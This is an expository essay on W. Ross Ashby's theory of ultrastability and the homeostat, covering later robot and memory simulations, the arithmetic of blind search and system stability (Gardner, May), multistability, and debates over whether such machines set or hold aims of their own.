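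Physiologists have since found something in single nerve cells that resembles a second loop. Turrigiano and colleagues reported in 1998 that neurons strengthened or weakened their incoming connections in a way that kept their firing rate within bounds. This supports the idea that a vital quantity can govern the parameters that affect it, but not the blind draw of new values, because the neurons adjust in the direction that corrects the error.

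### Robots with inverted vision

The finding about neurons suited a line of work that began with the psychologist J. G. Taylor, who studied people wearing glasses that distorted their field of view and used Ashby's theory to explain how they adapted. In 2000 Di Paolo tried a simple version of this study on simulated robots. Artificial evolution had produced robots that steered towards a light and kept their own internal changes small. Their essential variables were the activities of their artificial neurons, whose connections could change only while those activities were out of bounds.

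Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right light sensors. Each robot became internally unstable and its connections began to change, until eventually it steered towards the light again. The robots had never encountered inverted vision during their evolution, so they had no ready-made response to it.

This is closer to Ashby's kitten than anything the homeostat did, because the robot has to move through a world to get its result. But the second loop acted to calm the neurons and did not measure the distance to the light, so a robot could have calmed its neurons while sitting in the dark. It also recovered its light-seeking because evolution had selected robots in which calm neurons and light-seeking went together. When an essential variable stands in for something else that matters, success depends on the link between them, which ultrastability does not guarantee.

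In 2010 Santos, Husbands and Froese extended the idea to vision that repeatedly switched back and forth, in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*. Their simulated agent had two sensors, two motors and a network of three neurons. It ran for 15,000 simulated seconds, and its sensors swapped places every 250 seconds. A neuron's connections changed only when its bias-corrected activation went outside the range from −2 to 2. The researchers used evolution to tune 36 parameters in a population of 100 agents, then ran the best agent 10,000 times.

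This agent performed well with normal vision throughout its life. With inverted vision, it mostly turned in circles at first, but its score rose from near zero over about 10,000 seconds, or some twenty spells of inversion. By the end it approached the light with either kind of vision. The adapted agent could also go from one condition to the other without its neurons leaving their stable range, so it no longer needed a disturbance to switch. The plastic changes had gradually produced one set of connections that suited both conditions, whereas the homeostat would have needed luck to find such a setting.

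However, Santos and colleagues designed their scoring to produce this outcome. They wanted an adaptation to study, so they rewarded agents that failed under inverted vision in the first half of life and succeeded in the second. The experiment therefore shows how an adapting system can work internally, but it is poor evidence that systems will adapt to something neither they nor their designers have met before. Di Paolo's robots are better evidence for that.

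Neither Di Paolo's model nor its successor tests blind search, because evolution chose the rules by which their connections change. A great deal of trial and error had therefore taken place before the agent's life began. *Dynamic Homeostasis in Packet Switching Networks* (2014), which applies homeostatic ideas to Internet congestion, treats Di Paolo's scheme as a new version of ultrastability and random updating as Ashby's own method.

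### A robot with random resets

Other simulations kept Ashby's random switching. In *Homeostats for the 21st Century?*, Franchi (2013) simulated the original device with both its feedback loops and its random switching. He reported that Ashby's claims about adaptation needed to be "slightly weakened" but the overall results held. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle simulated a robot with the classic design and found that adding units made it take longer to adapt.

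Battle then built a real robot. Ashby had suggested that a homeostat on wheels could seek out bright places if its trigger limits were suitable. Battle's robot had four light sensors and two units, one for each motor. The second loop checked the essential variables every three seconds. If the light had fallen below a minimum, or a motor had run to its extreme, the robot drew new random values for its connections. Battle counted a setting as stable if it lasted a minute, or twenty checks.

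The robot found many stable settings, and in many of them it spun on the spot. Battle called these solutions degenerate and was more interested in one that sent the robot round the lamp in reverse, completing a circle about every 6.7 seconds. But spinning counts as adaptation by Ashby's definition because it keeps the light steady, and nothing in the second loop favours the orbit. An experimenter who wants the orbit has to build that preference into the essential variables or, as Battle did, choose among the results afterwards.

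The robot also had a good deal of help. If it strayed too far from the lamp, a separate routine brought it back to a fixed distance and pointed it in a fixed direction before the next draw. If it hit the lamp, it backed away for a second. Battle had also processed the sensor signals to give the lamp's direction regardless of its distance, and had cut the connections between the two units after simulations showed that the robot could manage without them. These were reasonable engineering choices, but they kept the search space small and gave the robot a recovery routine that an animal lacks when it wanders too far from its food.

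### A memory with a slow loop

The most ambitious recent use of the idea keeps the two loops but no longer chooses new settings at random. Li starts from the Hopfield network, a standard model of memory whose connected units can restore a whole pattern from a damaged part of it. The usual version stores all its patterns at once and doesn't change afterward. If new patterns keep arriving, they corrupt the old ones, and beyond about 0.14 patterns per unit (14 patterns for a hundred units) recall fails completely.

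In Li's model, the fast loop matches an incoming pattern to a stored memory and follows the memory if it drifts slowly. The slow loop controls which memories exist. It creates a new one only when the error jumps above a high threshold, and ordinary matching resumes when the error falls below a lower threshold. Consolidated memories stay frozen, and the slow loop merges any that have become redundant.

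Li tested the model on synthetic data. Without a preset size, its store grew to about the size needed for the data and matched the result of a search that tried different capacities. The model kept old memories as it added new ones. Li acknowledges that it recalled individual memories no more accurately than strong existing methods.

This is useful evidence that separating fast correction from slow changes of structure helps. We can learn little from it about Ashby's own second loop, because that loop replaces one setting with another and keeps no copy, whereas Li's adds to what is there and protects it. A system like Li's could therefore go back to an old solution when old conditions returned. *Mortal Computation* mentions updated versions of the homeostat with more sophisticated learning and some ability to anticipate.

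### Does the machine only settle down?

A homeostat that has found a good setting sits with its magnets at the centre until someone disturbs it. Some critics think this is a poor model of life. Franchi reads Ashby as holding that adaptation to the environment governs everything living things do, so their behaviour originates outside them, and he thinks this view deserves reconsideration. *Ashby's Passive Contingent Machines Are not Alive*, a commentary on Franchi's article, accepts this reading of Ashby but rejects the theory. It argues that living beings actively pursue goals, and that researchers who start from passive machines have persistently failed to build lifelike agents because of that starting point.

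*Standing on the Broad Shoulders of Ashby* (2013) replies that the critics have confused the quantities that homeostasis keeps still with the organism that keeps them still, which may be extremely active. Similarly, it argues, a mechanism without purposes can make up an organism that has them. Ashby had made a similar point in the preface to his book. He granted that a tendency towards stability would mean little in an inert system, but thought that in a system as active as the brain it would lead to self-preservation through complex behaviour. A further commentary, *Interpreting Ashby*, finds support for Franchi's reading in the second edition of *Design for a Brain* but says that the first allows the opposite reading. It also warns against treating the homeostat as Ashby's final position.

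Battle's robot supports part of the reply. It kept moving as it circled the lamp, and its essential variables stayed within their limits. But it was equally stable when it spun on the spot, and the second loop would have left it spinning for as long as the light lasted. The second loop is idle while the essential variables are within their limits, so the activity in an ultrastable system comes from its parts and its surroundings. In a society organized this way, the second loop would replace laws and offices that failed, but any wish to improve ones that worked would have to come from elsewhere.

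## How long does blind search take, and when does it come too late?

The homeostat found stable settings within a few steps, but it had only four units. Larger versions simulated by Battle took longer to adapt, and a human brain has many billions of nerve cells. Ashby left this difficulty until the eleventh chapter of his 1952 book, where he admitted that "success at the millionth trial is equivalent to failure". An ultrastable system keeps a good setting once it finds one, but it may perish before it does.

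### A thousand parts

Suppose a system has 1,000 parts, and each has to take a suitable value. Every part that is searching draws a new value once a second, and each draw has a 50% chance of being suitable. How closely the parts depend on each other determines how long the search takes.

If no part can settle until all of them are right, a draw succeeds only when all 1,000 parts come out right at once, each with a probability of one half. At one draw per second, the expected wait is 2^1000 seconds, or about 3 × 10^291 centuries, compared with about 140 million centuries for the age of the universe.

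Now suppose the parts can settle one after another. Each part takes two seconds on average, so the whole search takes about 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes.

The search is faster still if all the parts draw new values at the same time and each keeps its value once it is right. About 500 parts are still wrong after one second, 250 after two, and one after ten. The last part settles after about 11 seconds on average. Doubling the number of parts adds only one second.

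| Number of parts | All right at once | One after another | Redrawing only the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 minutes | 20 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 100 | 4 × 10^22 years | 200 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10^293 years | 2,000 seconds | 11 seconds |

Ashby used the same example in 1952 but made some arithmetic errors. For parts that settle in turn, he gave the time as N/p, where N is the number of parts and p is each part's chance of success per second. That gives 2,000 seconds, but he wrote "about 8 minutes", apparently because he multiplied by a half instead of dividing by it. For parts that search simultaneously, he gave about half a second, although his estimate of 1/p gives two seconds. Even two seconds is too short, because it is the average for a single part and the system has to wait for the slowest of a thousand. These errors don't affect his conclusion, because the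 first search is still hopeless and the other two are still easy.

He also imagined watching traffic until cars had gone past with number plates ending in 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. If the digits have to appear in order on ten consecutive cars, the average wait is 10 billion cars. If other cars may come in between, the average wait is 100 cars (Ashby wrote "about fifty"), because each digit takes ten cars on average. Crystals grow in a similar way. The smallest visible crystal contains billions of molecules, which would never all fall into place together, but a single molecule can attach to a crystal that has already started to form.

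The number of environments matters as much as the number of parts. In one test, Ashby reversed a connection on the homeostat by hand from time to time, and the machine kept the first setting that was stable with the connection either way. He assumed that a setting has one chance in ten of suiting any given environment, independently of the others, and that finding a setting for a single environment takes a second on average. Finding a setting that suits three environments then takes about a minute and a half, and finding one that suits twenty takes 3.2 billion centuries. Children become competent adults in about twenty years, so they cannot be searching blindly for a single setting that suits every environment.

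### How often is a random system stable?

The even chance for each part was an assumption. In a machine like the homeostat, a setting's stability depends on all the connections together, so the chance of stability has to be calculated for the whole system.

With one variable, the chance of stability is a half, as it was for dx/dt = ax. With two variables, four numbers describe how each variable affects itself and the other. The system is stable if the two self-effects sum to less than zero and their product is greater than the product of the two cross-effects. If all four numbers come from the same distribution, symmetric about zero, each condition holds half the time. Reversing all four signs reverses the first condition but does not affect the second, so both hold a quarter of the time.

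Ashby had no formula for larger systems. He filled square tables with whole numbers between −9 and +9, taken from a book of random numbers, and tested each table for stability. The labour grew roughly as the fifth power of the number of variables, which limited the size of the systems he could test. He thought the results "prove little", but they suggested that large random systems are rarely stable, and he recommended assuming that a large system is unstable unless there is evidence that it is stable.

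Making every variable stable by itself raises the chance that a two-variable system is stable from a quarter to three quarters, but it does not guarantee that the whole system is stable. Ashby gave an example of three variables that are stable individually and in pairs but unstable when all three are joined.

If the chance that a draw gives a stable system kept halving with each added variable, as it does from one to two, a homeostat with 100 units would need about 10^30 draws. At two seconds a draw, the search would take far longer than the age of the universe. Weintraub and Makridakis (1971), in *On the synthesis of general systems*, extended Ashby's work and found that the chance does fall exponentially for linear systems, in which each effect is proportional to its cause. Porter and Crossley (1972), in *Probability of Stability of Linear Dynamical Systems*, compared theoretical results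 with the figures Ashby had found by testing.

In all these random systems, nearly every variable affects every other. In *Critical Degenerateness in Large Linear Systems*, Gardner (1968), working under Ashby's guidance at the University of Illinois, studied what happens when most of the links are missing. He made every variable stable by itself and varied the share of links set to zero. Even this restricted class contained more than 10^100 systems of ten variables, and a computer needed over a minute to check one, so he took random samples.

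A system with four variables had a 75 per cent chance of being stable when 58 per cent of its links were absent. With ten variables, 83 per cent had to be absent for the same chance, which leaves about 15 of the 90 possible links. In small systems the chance of stability rose smoothly as links were removed, but with seven or more variables it went from very low to very high within a narrow range. Gardner explained this by feedback. If every variable settles when left alone, only a loop of effects through several variables can make the system unstable, and removing links breaks these loops.

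Gardner and Ashby published the finding in *Nature* in 1970, for systems of four, seven and ten variables. Two years later the ecologist Robert May worked out what happens in much larger systems. Suppose there are n variables, each of which returns to rest at a rate of one when left alone. Let C be the probability that one variable directly affects another, and let σ measure the typical strength of the effects, which are as likely to be positive as negative. When n is large, the system is almost certainly stable if

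σ < 1/√(nC)

and almost certainly unstable if σ is greater than this. With 100 variables and a tenth of the links present, nC is 10, so the typical strength must stay below about 0.32. With 1,000 variables and the same density of links, it must stay below 0.1.

May's condition also shows how the permitted number of links changes as a system grows, which Gardner's samples had left open. The curve Gardner fitted to his results implied that a system of twenty variables could have only five links, fewer than a system of ten. He found this implausible and guessed that the share of absent links would level off at around 90 per cent. By May's formula, that share keeps rising towards 100 per cent, but the number of links grows in proportion to the number of variables. Each variable can therefore affect about the same number of others, however large the system becomes.

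Later work has qualified this result. *Conditional random matrix ensembles and the stability of dynamical systems* points out that May assumed the strengths of the links are independent and come from the same distribution. Real food webs and economies have more structure. The same paper shows that no single property, such as the number of species, is enough to determine how likely a system is to be stable. *Supplemental Information*, the appendix to a study of random systems, reports simulations in which more systems with over ten components were stable when the components responded at different rates. This advantage grew with system size, but stable systems could still be rare.

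These results matter for ultrastability because its second loop makes random draws, and they give the chance that a draw succeeds. That chance falls sharply when a large system has many strong links. The results don't show that large systems have to be unstable, since a system that has lasted a long time is hardly a random draw.

### Parts that adapt separately

Ashby's remedy was to stop treating the system as fully connected. He first considered the opposite extreme, a set of small ultrastable systems with no links between them. Each one searches for its own setting and holds it once found, while the others keep searching. The whole set improves gradually, which the homeostat could not do, and new adaptations leave old ones intact.

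Ashby used G. H. Parker's experiment on sea anemones as a living example. Parker fed one side of an anemone's mouth pieces of meat alternating with filter paper soaked in meat juice. The anemone accepted both for eight or ten trials, then took only the meat. When Parker switched to the other side, it accepted the paper again and had to relearn to refuse it. The experiment supports Ashby's point that different parts of one animal can learn independently. It also shows a drawback of this separation, because what one part had learned didn't help the other.

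The parts of a brain cannot be completely separate, because the brain has to co-ordinate eyes with hands. Ashby therefore wanted parts that affect each other at some times but not at others. He showed that two parts are independent whenever everything between them stays constant. For example, a wire connects two telephones, but neither affects the other until somebody makes a call.

A variable that is sometimes constant and sometimes changing can therefore connect and disconnect the parts on either side of it. Such variables are common wherever there is a threshold, because they stay constant below it, and nerve tissue has many thresholds. Ashby argued that a system of N such variables, with k active on average, is about as hard to stabilise as an ordinary system of k variables. So a system of 1,000 variables may be manageable if only five or six are changing at a time.

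Ashby called the resulting design *multistable*. It consists of many small ultrastable systems, and the links between them are active only intermittently. When a variable reaches its limit, it must change only the step-mechanisms of its own subsystem, and these must directly affect only that subsystem. Otherwise, one failing part would keep changing the settings of parts that were working.

Each subsystem responds to the others much as an animal responds to its environment. Ashby demonstrated this with three homeostat units, using bars to make unit 1 interact with unit 2 when its magnet was above the centre and with unit 3 when it was below. The first setting was unstable with unit 2. The second worked with unit 2 but failed with unit 3, and the third worked with unit 3 but failed with unit 2. The fourth also failed, but the fifth happened to work with both, and it stayed.

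The machine can settle by the quicker method without anything in it having to choose that method. Suppose eight variables can become stable either all together or as two separate groups of four, and that the chance of stability halves with each variable. A group of four then takes 16 draws on average, so two groups in succession take 32, while all eight together take 256. The groups will therefore nearly always settle first. Ashby compared this with a chemical reaction that could in principle happen when 13 molecules collide at once. In practice it happens through a series of steps that each involve only a few molecules, because collisions between a few molecules are much more frequent.

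The order of learning sometimes matters. A puppy must learn to run before it can learn to catch rabbits. A learner driver can practise steering on an empty road, and changing gear on a bench, before doing both in traffic. At first, changing gear makes the car swerve towards the pavement, but for a skilled driver it has no effect on the steering. Ashby pointed out that the driver has learned to keep the two activities apart as well as to co-ordinate them. In the simplest case, this serial learning is the search that takes 2,000 seconds, since each part starts only after the one before is finished.

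Ashby kept these ideas in the 1960 edition, which has chapters on temporary independence and on adaptation in serial and multistable systems. In 1952 he had gone further, arguing that the nervous system must be roughly multistable because it can learn something new without losing what it learned before. His argument assumes that the brain has no permanently separate parts and no special machinery for particular tasks. It is weaker than it seems, because an inherited division of labour would also protect old learning. Multistability is much more convincing as an answer to the problem of search time, and May's arithmetic supports it. Random communities of twelve species with 15 per cent of their links present are almost never stable, but about 35 per cent are stable when the links are arranged in three separate blocks of four species at the same average density.

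### When a shock joins the parts

A multistable system adapts quickly because most of its links are inactive most of the time. A shock that activates all of them removes this advantage.

A shock that damages many parts is less serious if the parts can recover independently. Suppose twenty institutions fail in the same week, each trial of a new arrangement takes a month, and half of all arrangements work. If each institution can recover without the others, the last one does so after about six months. If all twenty must find a working arrangement in the same month, the expected time is 2^20 months, or about 87,000 years. Repairing them one at a time would take about 40 months, but the first would have to work without the others. That may be impossible after a power cut if the pumps need electricity, the power station needs the pumps for cooling water, and the repair crews need telephones that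 have also stopped working.

Past success offers little protection against such a shock. Ashby showed that the step-mechanisms stop changing once the subsystems are stable in every combination that actually occurs. If the subsystems have never all been active together, their settings haven't been tested in that combination. A system can therefore recover from a long series of local disturbances and still fail when all its subsystems interact at once. Ashby accepted that some environments are so richly connected that nothing known in his day could adapt to them.

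Separating two parts of a system by holding constant whatever lies between them can make them unstable. Ashby gave an example of three variables that are stable together. When one of them is fixed, the other two become unstable, because the third had been correcting them. Similarly, freezing prices or borders may isolate one part of a society from another, but it may also remove a correction that both depended on.

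Chadwick (1977), in *The Limits of the Plannable*, applied the results of Gardner, Ashby and May to social and economic planning. He took from Ashby the idea that systems stay reliable over long periods because they are not fully connected, and suggested that attempts to plan a society's future face the same limits. This is a reasonable warning against linking everything to everything else, but planners cannot use it to determine how many links are too many, because the critical values come from random systems and a society's institutions are not arranged at random.

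### Failures that Ashby conceded

A search can also fail because it never starts. Ashby admitted that an ultrastable system with its trigger limits in the wrong place may do nothing while an essential variable approaches a dangerous value. For example, animals usually spit out strychnine because it is intensely bitter. They have no defence against a tasteless poison, since nothing interrupts their chewing and swallowing.

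He also described Boyd and Nie's case of a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. When she was one, her parents noticed that her arm was crooked, and X-rays showed a recent fracture and dislocation that she had not complained about. Three months later she had the same injury in her other arm. Several times her mother smelt burning flesh and found her leaning calmly against a hot stove. The kitten learns about fire because the heat makes it change its behaviour, but this did not happen with the girl. Ashby treated this as a fault in the trigger limits. It could equally be described as a missing *sensor*, meaning whatever converts a state of the world into the signal that the second loop receives. The effect is the same, because damage that produces no signal cannot start a search.

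Some environments turn lethal without warning. Ashby imagined a homeostat connected to a hidden spring, which would drag the magnets away from the centre only if the machine passed through one particular state. The machine would do nothing to avoid that state, because its essential variables would be normal until the spring was released.

Hunters exploit this weakness. A stalking cat avoids alarming its prey for as long as it can, so that the prey goes from safety to mortal danger in an instant. People who poison rats need the first dose to be fatal, because a rat that falls ill and recovers may learn to avoid the poison. A second loop can therefore help only when a danger gets worse gradually or does some harm before it kills.

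Ashby argued that these failures support his theory, because he was trying to copy the living brain and a good copy should fail where the brain fails. This is a fair argument, but the failures are weak evidence for ultrastability in particular, since any creature that learns only from experience would be helpless against a tasteless poison. The failures also remain a problem for anyone who wants to use the design to keep something alive, even if animals fail in the same way.

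### Surviving one crisis

Even with warning of a crisis, the system has to finish its search before the essential variable crosses the survival limit. The distance between the trigger limit and the survival limit is the system's margin, and it restricts how many trials the system can make.

Suppose a town notices a shortage when it has food for 100 days, and each new way of organising supplies takes ten days to judge. If every failed attempt uses up food at the usual rate, the town has ten trials. Call the number of trials k and the chance that one succeeds p. A trial fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of surviving the crisis is

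1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1, ten trials give the town a 65 per cent chance of success. It needs 22 trials for a 90 per cent chance and 44 for 99 per cent. To complete 44 trials, it would have to store food for 440 days or find a way to judge each attempt in just over two days.

| Chance that one trial succeeds | Chance of surviving with ten trials | Trials needed for 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 7 |
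| 0.1 | 65% | 44 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 459 |
| 0.001 | 1% | 4,603 |

When p is small, the number of trials needed for a given level of safety is roughly proportional to 1/p. The chance that a large, fully connected system is stable may be far below one in a thousand, so no realistic margin would be enough. A search guided by a model of the surroundings could raise p by trying the most likely settings first, but a blind search has to rely on its margin.

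A wider margin between the trigger limit and the survival limit helps less if the variable grows faster the larger it gets. Take the equation dx/dt = ax again, with the trigger limit at 1 and the survival limit at 10. Suppose every bad setting makes a equal to 0.5, each trial lasts one unit of time, and the second loop keeps any setting under which x is falling. Four failed trials carry x to 1.65, 2.72, 4.48 and 7.39. A fifth failure would carry it past 10, so the system gets five trials. If half of all settings work, it has a 97 per cent chance of surviving. Doubling the survival limit to 20 adds only one more trial.

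Halving the length of each trial would do more, because it would allow ten draws. But Ashby listed trial length among the failures he conceded, and shorter trials help only if they are still long enough to distinguish good settings from bad ones.

If a system has 1,000 independent parts and cannot survive unless every one recovers, 44 trials per part are far too few. Each part has a 99 per cent chance of recovering in that many trials, but the chance that all of them do is less than one in ten thousand. Raising the chance for the whole system to 99 per cent takes about 110 trials per part. This is only two and a half times as many, which again shows that adding parts lengthens the search far less when the parts are independent.

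The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that each has the same chance of success. A search that never repeats a setting does better. If exactly one of ten settings works, trying ten different settings is certain to find it, whereas ten independent draws would find it only 65 per cent of the time. A single stepping switch on the homeostat had some of this advantage, because it went through all its positions before returning to the first. But each failure may weaken the system and so make later trials less likely to succeed.

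The assumption is most misleading when trials fail for a shared reason. Suppose that in half of all crises no available setting works, and in the other half each trial succeeds with probability 0.2. The average chance per trial is still 0.1, so the formula gives a 65 per cent chance of success within ten trials and 99 per cent within 44. The true chances are 45 and 50 per cent. Further trials add almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining failures come from crises that no setting can end.

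## Who sets the essential variables, and can they move?

The second loop changes the system's settings but cannot change the limits that trigger it. A kitten may try a hundred ways of behaving near a fire, while the skin temperature that makes it switch from one to another stays the same. In the homeostat, Ashby set this limit himself by building a relay that closed at a deflection of about 45 degrees. An animal's limits need some other explanation, since it has no builder.

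### What heredity supplies

Ashby looked to the genes. He had already argued that there are too few of them to specify a brain's connections, so he listed what they would have to settle for an egg to grow into an ultrastable animal:

1. The animal and its environment together form a determinate system, in which each state fixes what follows.
2. The system is active.
3. The species has definite essential variables.
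4. The animal has step-mechanisms.
5. The trigger limits of the step-mechanisms are all similar.
6. The trigger limits bear a suitable relation to the survival limits.

Repetition keeps the list short, because genes that can produce one step-mechanism with a suitable trigger limit can produce any number of them from the same instructions. Ashby didn't estimate how many genes are needed, but he thought the number was probably more than six and might well be fewer than an animal has.

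The six items on the list don't include a sensor for each essential variable, which the genes must also supply. A step-mechanism in a nerve cell cannot respond to blood sugar unless something turns the sugar level into a change in that cell. The omission is odd, because Ashby had shown a few pages earlier how much depends on the sensor.

### A selection slower than both loops

In Ashby's sketch of how mutations might build step-mechanisms one at a time, a new step-mechanism helps only if its trigger limit has a useful value. Selection could act strongly on this value. In the earlier example of a growing disturbance, a system with a trigger limit of 1 and a survival limit of 10 got five trials and survived a crisis 97 per cent of the time. An animal with a trigger limit of 5 would get only two trials and survive 75 per cent of the time. After ten crises, about 73 per cent of the early-triggering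 animals would still be alive, against 6 per cent of the late ones. A very low limit is also harmful, because ordinary gusts reach it and the system discards a sound setting each time. Over many generations, selection will tend to move the limits somewhere in between, without any individual animal adjusting its own.

Natural selection is in effect a third process, outside both loops and much slower than either. Like the second loop, it makes blind changes and discards the failures, but it discards them by killing animals, and it changes the limits only from one generation to the next. Ashby (1956), in *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, assigned the major strategies to heredity and the minor ones to the brain.

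Selection can change trigger limits much more freely than survival limits. The temperature that kills a kitten depends on the chemistry of its tissues. A mutation might make the tissues hardier, but it cannot simply make a fatal temperature safe. The trigger limit is a property of a mechanism, and a mutation could set it to almost any value, including useless ones. Ashby conceded that some trigger limits are misplaced. These are limits that selection has had no occasion, or no means, to correct.

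### Changing the goal without moving the limits

Ashby also asked how a system can seek one goal today and another tomorrow. The obvious way is to move its trigger limits. If the limits are 0 and 5, the system changes its settings until the variable stays between them. If something then moves the limits to 15 and 20, the system searches again and settles in the new range.

His other method leaves the limits alone. Take an ultrastable system U, which acts on some variable in its surroundings with the value a. A sensor converts a into a signal, and U's trigger limits for that signal are 0 and 10. If the sensor sends 5a − 20, the signal stays within its limits only when

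0 ≤ 5a − 20 ≤ 10, which means 4 ≤ a ≤ 6.

Any setting that lets a stray further takes the signal to a limit and brings on the next jump. U therefore ends up with a setting that holds a within one unit of 5. Now suppose someone changes the sensor so that it sends 5a + 5. The condition becomes

0 ≤ 5a + 5 ≤ 10, which means −1 ≤ a ≤ 1.

When the change occurs, a is about 5, so the signal rises from 5 to 30, outside the limits, which are still 0 and 10. The step-mechanisms then jump until they reach a setting that holds a within one unit of 0. Someone who watched only U would see it leave its limits and come back, as it does after any disturbance, while someone who watched a would conclude that the system had changed its goal.

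Ashby drew attention to the number added at the end, which moves the target, but the multiplier also matters because it sets the target's width. If the sensor sends ma + b, with m positive, U keeps a between −b/m and (10 − b)/m, a band 10/m wide. The band is two units wide when m is 5 and a hundred when m is 0.1, so the goal loosens as the sensor becomes less sensitive. If m falls to zero, the signal no longer depends on a, and a can go anywhere, which is roughly the position of the girl who felt no pain.

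A slow change in the sensor is harder to notice than a sudden one. Suppose U has found a setting with which the first loop holds the signal at 5, and b then rises slowly from −20 to 5. To keep the signal at 5, the first loop has to move a from 5 to 0. The signal never approaches a limit, so the second loop stays idle even though the goal has moved exactly as far as it did before.

Ashby's more practical example was a mobile system that seeks bright places, the idea from which Battle later built a robot. With a red filter over its light sensor, the machine registers green light as darkness, so it seeks red places and avoids green ones. A green filter has the opposite effect. If the sensor instead converts temperature into light, so that a hot place produces a bright signal, the machine seeks heat. If the conversion is reversed, it seeks cold. Ashby concluded that whatever controls the sensor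 controls the goal.

He thought sex hormones might work in a similar way. A hormone that is either present or absent can give an animal at most two ways of behaving, but each can be as elaborate as the nervous system allows, so complicated courtship behavior doesn't imply a complicated switch. The mechanisms that respond to the hormone evolved by natural selection, so an animal's goals can change during its life without the animal having chosen the goals or the switch between them.

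Ashby came nearest to describing a system that sets its own limits in his notes of 1957, where he considered "sub-essential variables" that the system finds for itself. He wanted to break one major good into minor goods and give each its own ultrastable system. For example, an animal that needs food might come to maintain its closeness to a stream where it finds fish. That closeness matters only as a means to food, so if the fish leave and the animal stays, it will starve.

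### The machine that Ashby trained

A trainer can redirect a system without altering its limits or its sensors. In Ashby's terms, punishment is any stimulation strong enough to make the step-mechanisms change value. If an owner punishes a dog whenever it jumps into a chair, any setting that leads the dog to the chair gets replaced, while a setting that keeps it on the floor lasts. The owner must not punish the dog when it behaves well, or the good settings will be replaced too. An object can also act as the trainer. When a sheet of glass separates a pike from some minnows, the pike is punished by hitting the glass each time it dashes at them.

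Ashby showed the process on three units of the homeostat, with himself as the trainer. He pushed magnet 1 and watched magnet 2. If magnet 2 moved the same way, which was the forbidden response, he drove magnet 3 past its trigger limit. The machine gave the forbidden response on the first two tests, so he did this both times, and the stepping switches moved. On the third test, magnet 2 moved in the opposite direction, which was the desired response, so he left magnet 3 alone. The machine gave the desired response again on the fourth and fifth tests.

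The experimenter had not moved any trigger limit or picked the setting that finally worked. Before he joined in, nothing made magnet 3 swing over when magnets 1 and 2 moved together. By following his rule, he made the swing depend on that movement, and the machine adapted to this as it would to any other regular feature of its surroundings. Ashby pointed out that an experimenter has two roles, first deciding the rules and then obeying them, and that an untrained assistant or a piece of apparatus could take over the second. In 1956 Ashby divided the environments to which a system must adapt into those with a teacher and those without.

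Ashby described an experiment in which Culler and colleagues changed only the rule for when a dog received a shock. At first they sounded a tone and shocked the dog's leg whatever it did. After a few sessions the tone alone made the dog struggle with its whole body and pull back the leg. Then they gave the shock only if the dog failed to raise its foot, and the struggling soon narrowed to a precise lift of the leg. The shock hurt as much as before and the dog had the same nerves, but its behaviour now determined whether the shock came.

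When the trainer leaves, the trained response continues until something starts another search, which may discard it along with the setting that produced it.

### Four things that can stay fixed

When people call a system's essential variables fixed, they may have any of four things in mind.

| What stays fixed | An example of its changing |
|---|---|
| The list of essential variables | A quantity that could take any value acquires limits |
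| The limits | The permitted range moves from 0–5 to 15–20 |
| The sensor | It sends 5a + 5 instead of 5a − 20 |
| What the signal stands for in the world | A shock comes to mean that the dog kept its foot down |

Changing the sensor always changes what the signal stands for, but this can also change while the sensor stays the same. Ashby mentions thirsty dogs with an opening in the gullet, through which the water they swallowed ran out. They drank roughly the amount they lacked and then stopped, although no water had reached the stomach. He used the example to show that reward depends on specialised mechanisms that nobody yet understood. It also shows how a signal can lose its meaning, because the opening broke the link a healthy dog has between swallowing enough water and having enough in the body, without affecting whatever told the dog to stop.

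The same thing could happen to a society. Suppose its constitution requires at least 2,000 calories a day for each person, and an office measures this by counting the food that shops sell. At first people eat everything they buy, and the count is 2,400. Later they throw away a third of it and eat only 1,600 calories, but the count is still 2,400, so the second loop does not start. This can happen without anyone changing the list, the limit or the method of counting, or interfering with the measurement.

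An order that preserved only its list of essential variables and their limits could therefore drift far from what its founders wanted to protect. To prevent this, it would also have to preserve the connection between the signal and the world, which may mean changing the sensor. In the food example, the office would have to start counting what people eat instead of keeping its old method of measurement.

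None of the four senses requires the essential variable itself to stay still, but the biologist Stuart Kauffman treated it as fixed in his models of how genes control each other. These were Boolean networks, in which every part is either on or off and its inputs determine what it does next. Gecow (2010) recounts in *More than two equally probable variants of signal in Kauffman networks* that Kauffman took the idea of essential variables from Ashby and suggested that holding a variable fixed was the simplest way to represent it as within bounds. He then looked for networks with large "frozen" regions, where nothing changes.

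Gecow applied this simplification to a refrigerator thermostat and concluded that it removes the negative feedback from the model. A rise in temperature starts the motor, and a fall stops it. If the temperature in the model can never change, the motor has nothing to respond to, and the model no longer explains why the food stays cold. Gecow complains that Kauffman's approach then explains the stability by the general structure of the network, when it really comes from regulators that natural selection has built.

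Gecow also questions an experiment that others had used to support Kauffman's approach. The researchers knocked out genes and measured the effects, but only in organisms that kept growing. The sample therefore included only effects that the organisms' regulation could cope with, so it is no surprise that the survivors looked stable. This is a good objection, but Gecow's larger claim, that living things are chaotic and lie further from order than Kauffman supposed, is by his own account only an intuitive estimate.

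An essential variable must be able to move, because an ultrastable system detects a bad setting only when the variable reaches a trigger limit. Treating the variable as fixed does little harm in a rough description of the outcome, since a body temperature that stays between 36 and 38 degrees for seventy years is nearly constant, but it leaves out this mechanism.

### Does the system have aims of its own?

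A target-seeking torpedo corrects its course by feedback, but few people would say that it cares about the ship. Critics of cybernetics think that Ashby's machines are in the same position, because somebody else sets their limits. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, distinguish the goals that an artefact has because people use it for something from the goals that an organism generates for itself. Their main argument, taken from the philosopher Hans Jonas, is that a feedback machine exists whether or not it is running, whereas an organism has to keep going to exist at all, and so has something to be concerned about. On this view, giving a robot an internal "value system" is not enough to give it purposes of its own, because it will carry on existing whatever it does.

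This argument clearly counts against the homeostat, because its owner can switch it off at night and find it intact in the morning. The argument is less secure as a general theory of purpose. Froese and Ziemke concede that a precarious existence does not logically entail a meaningful point of view, and they ask readers to judge the step from one to the other by how well it makes sense of the whole subject.

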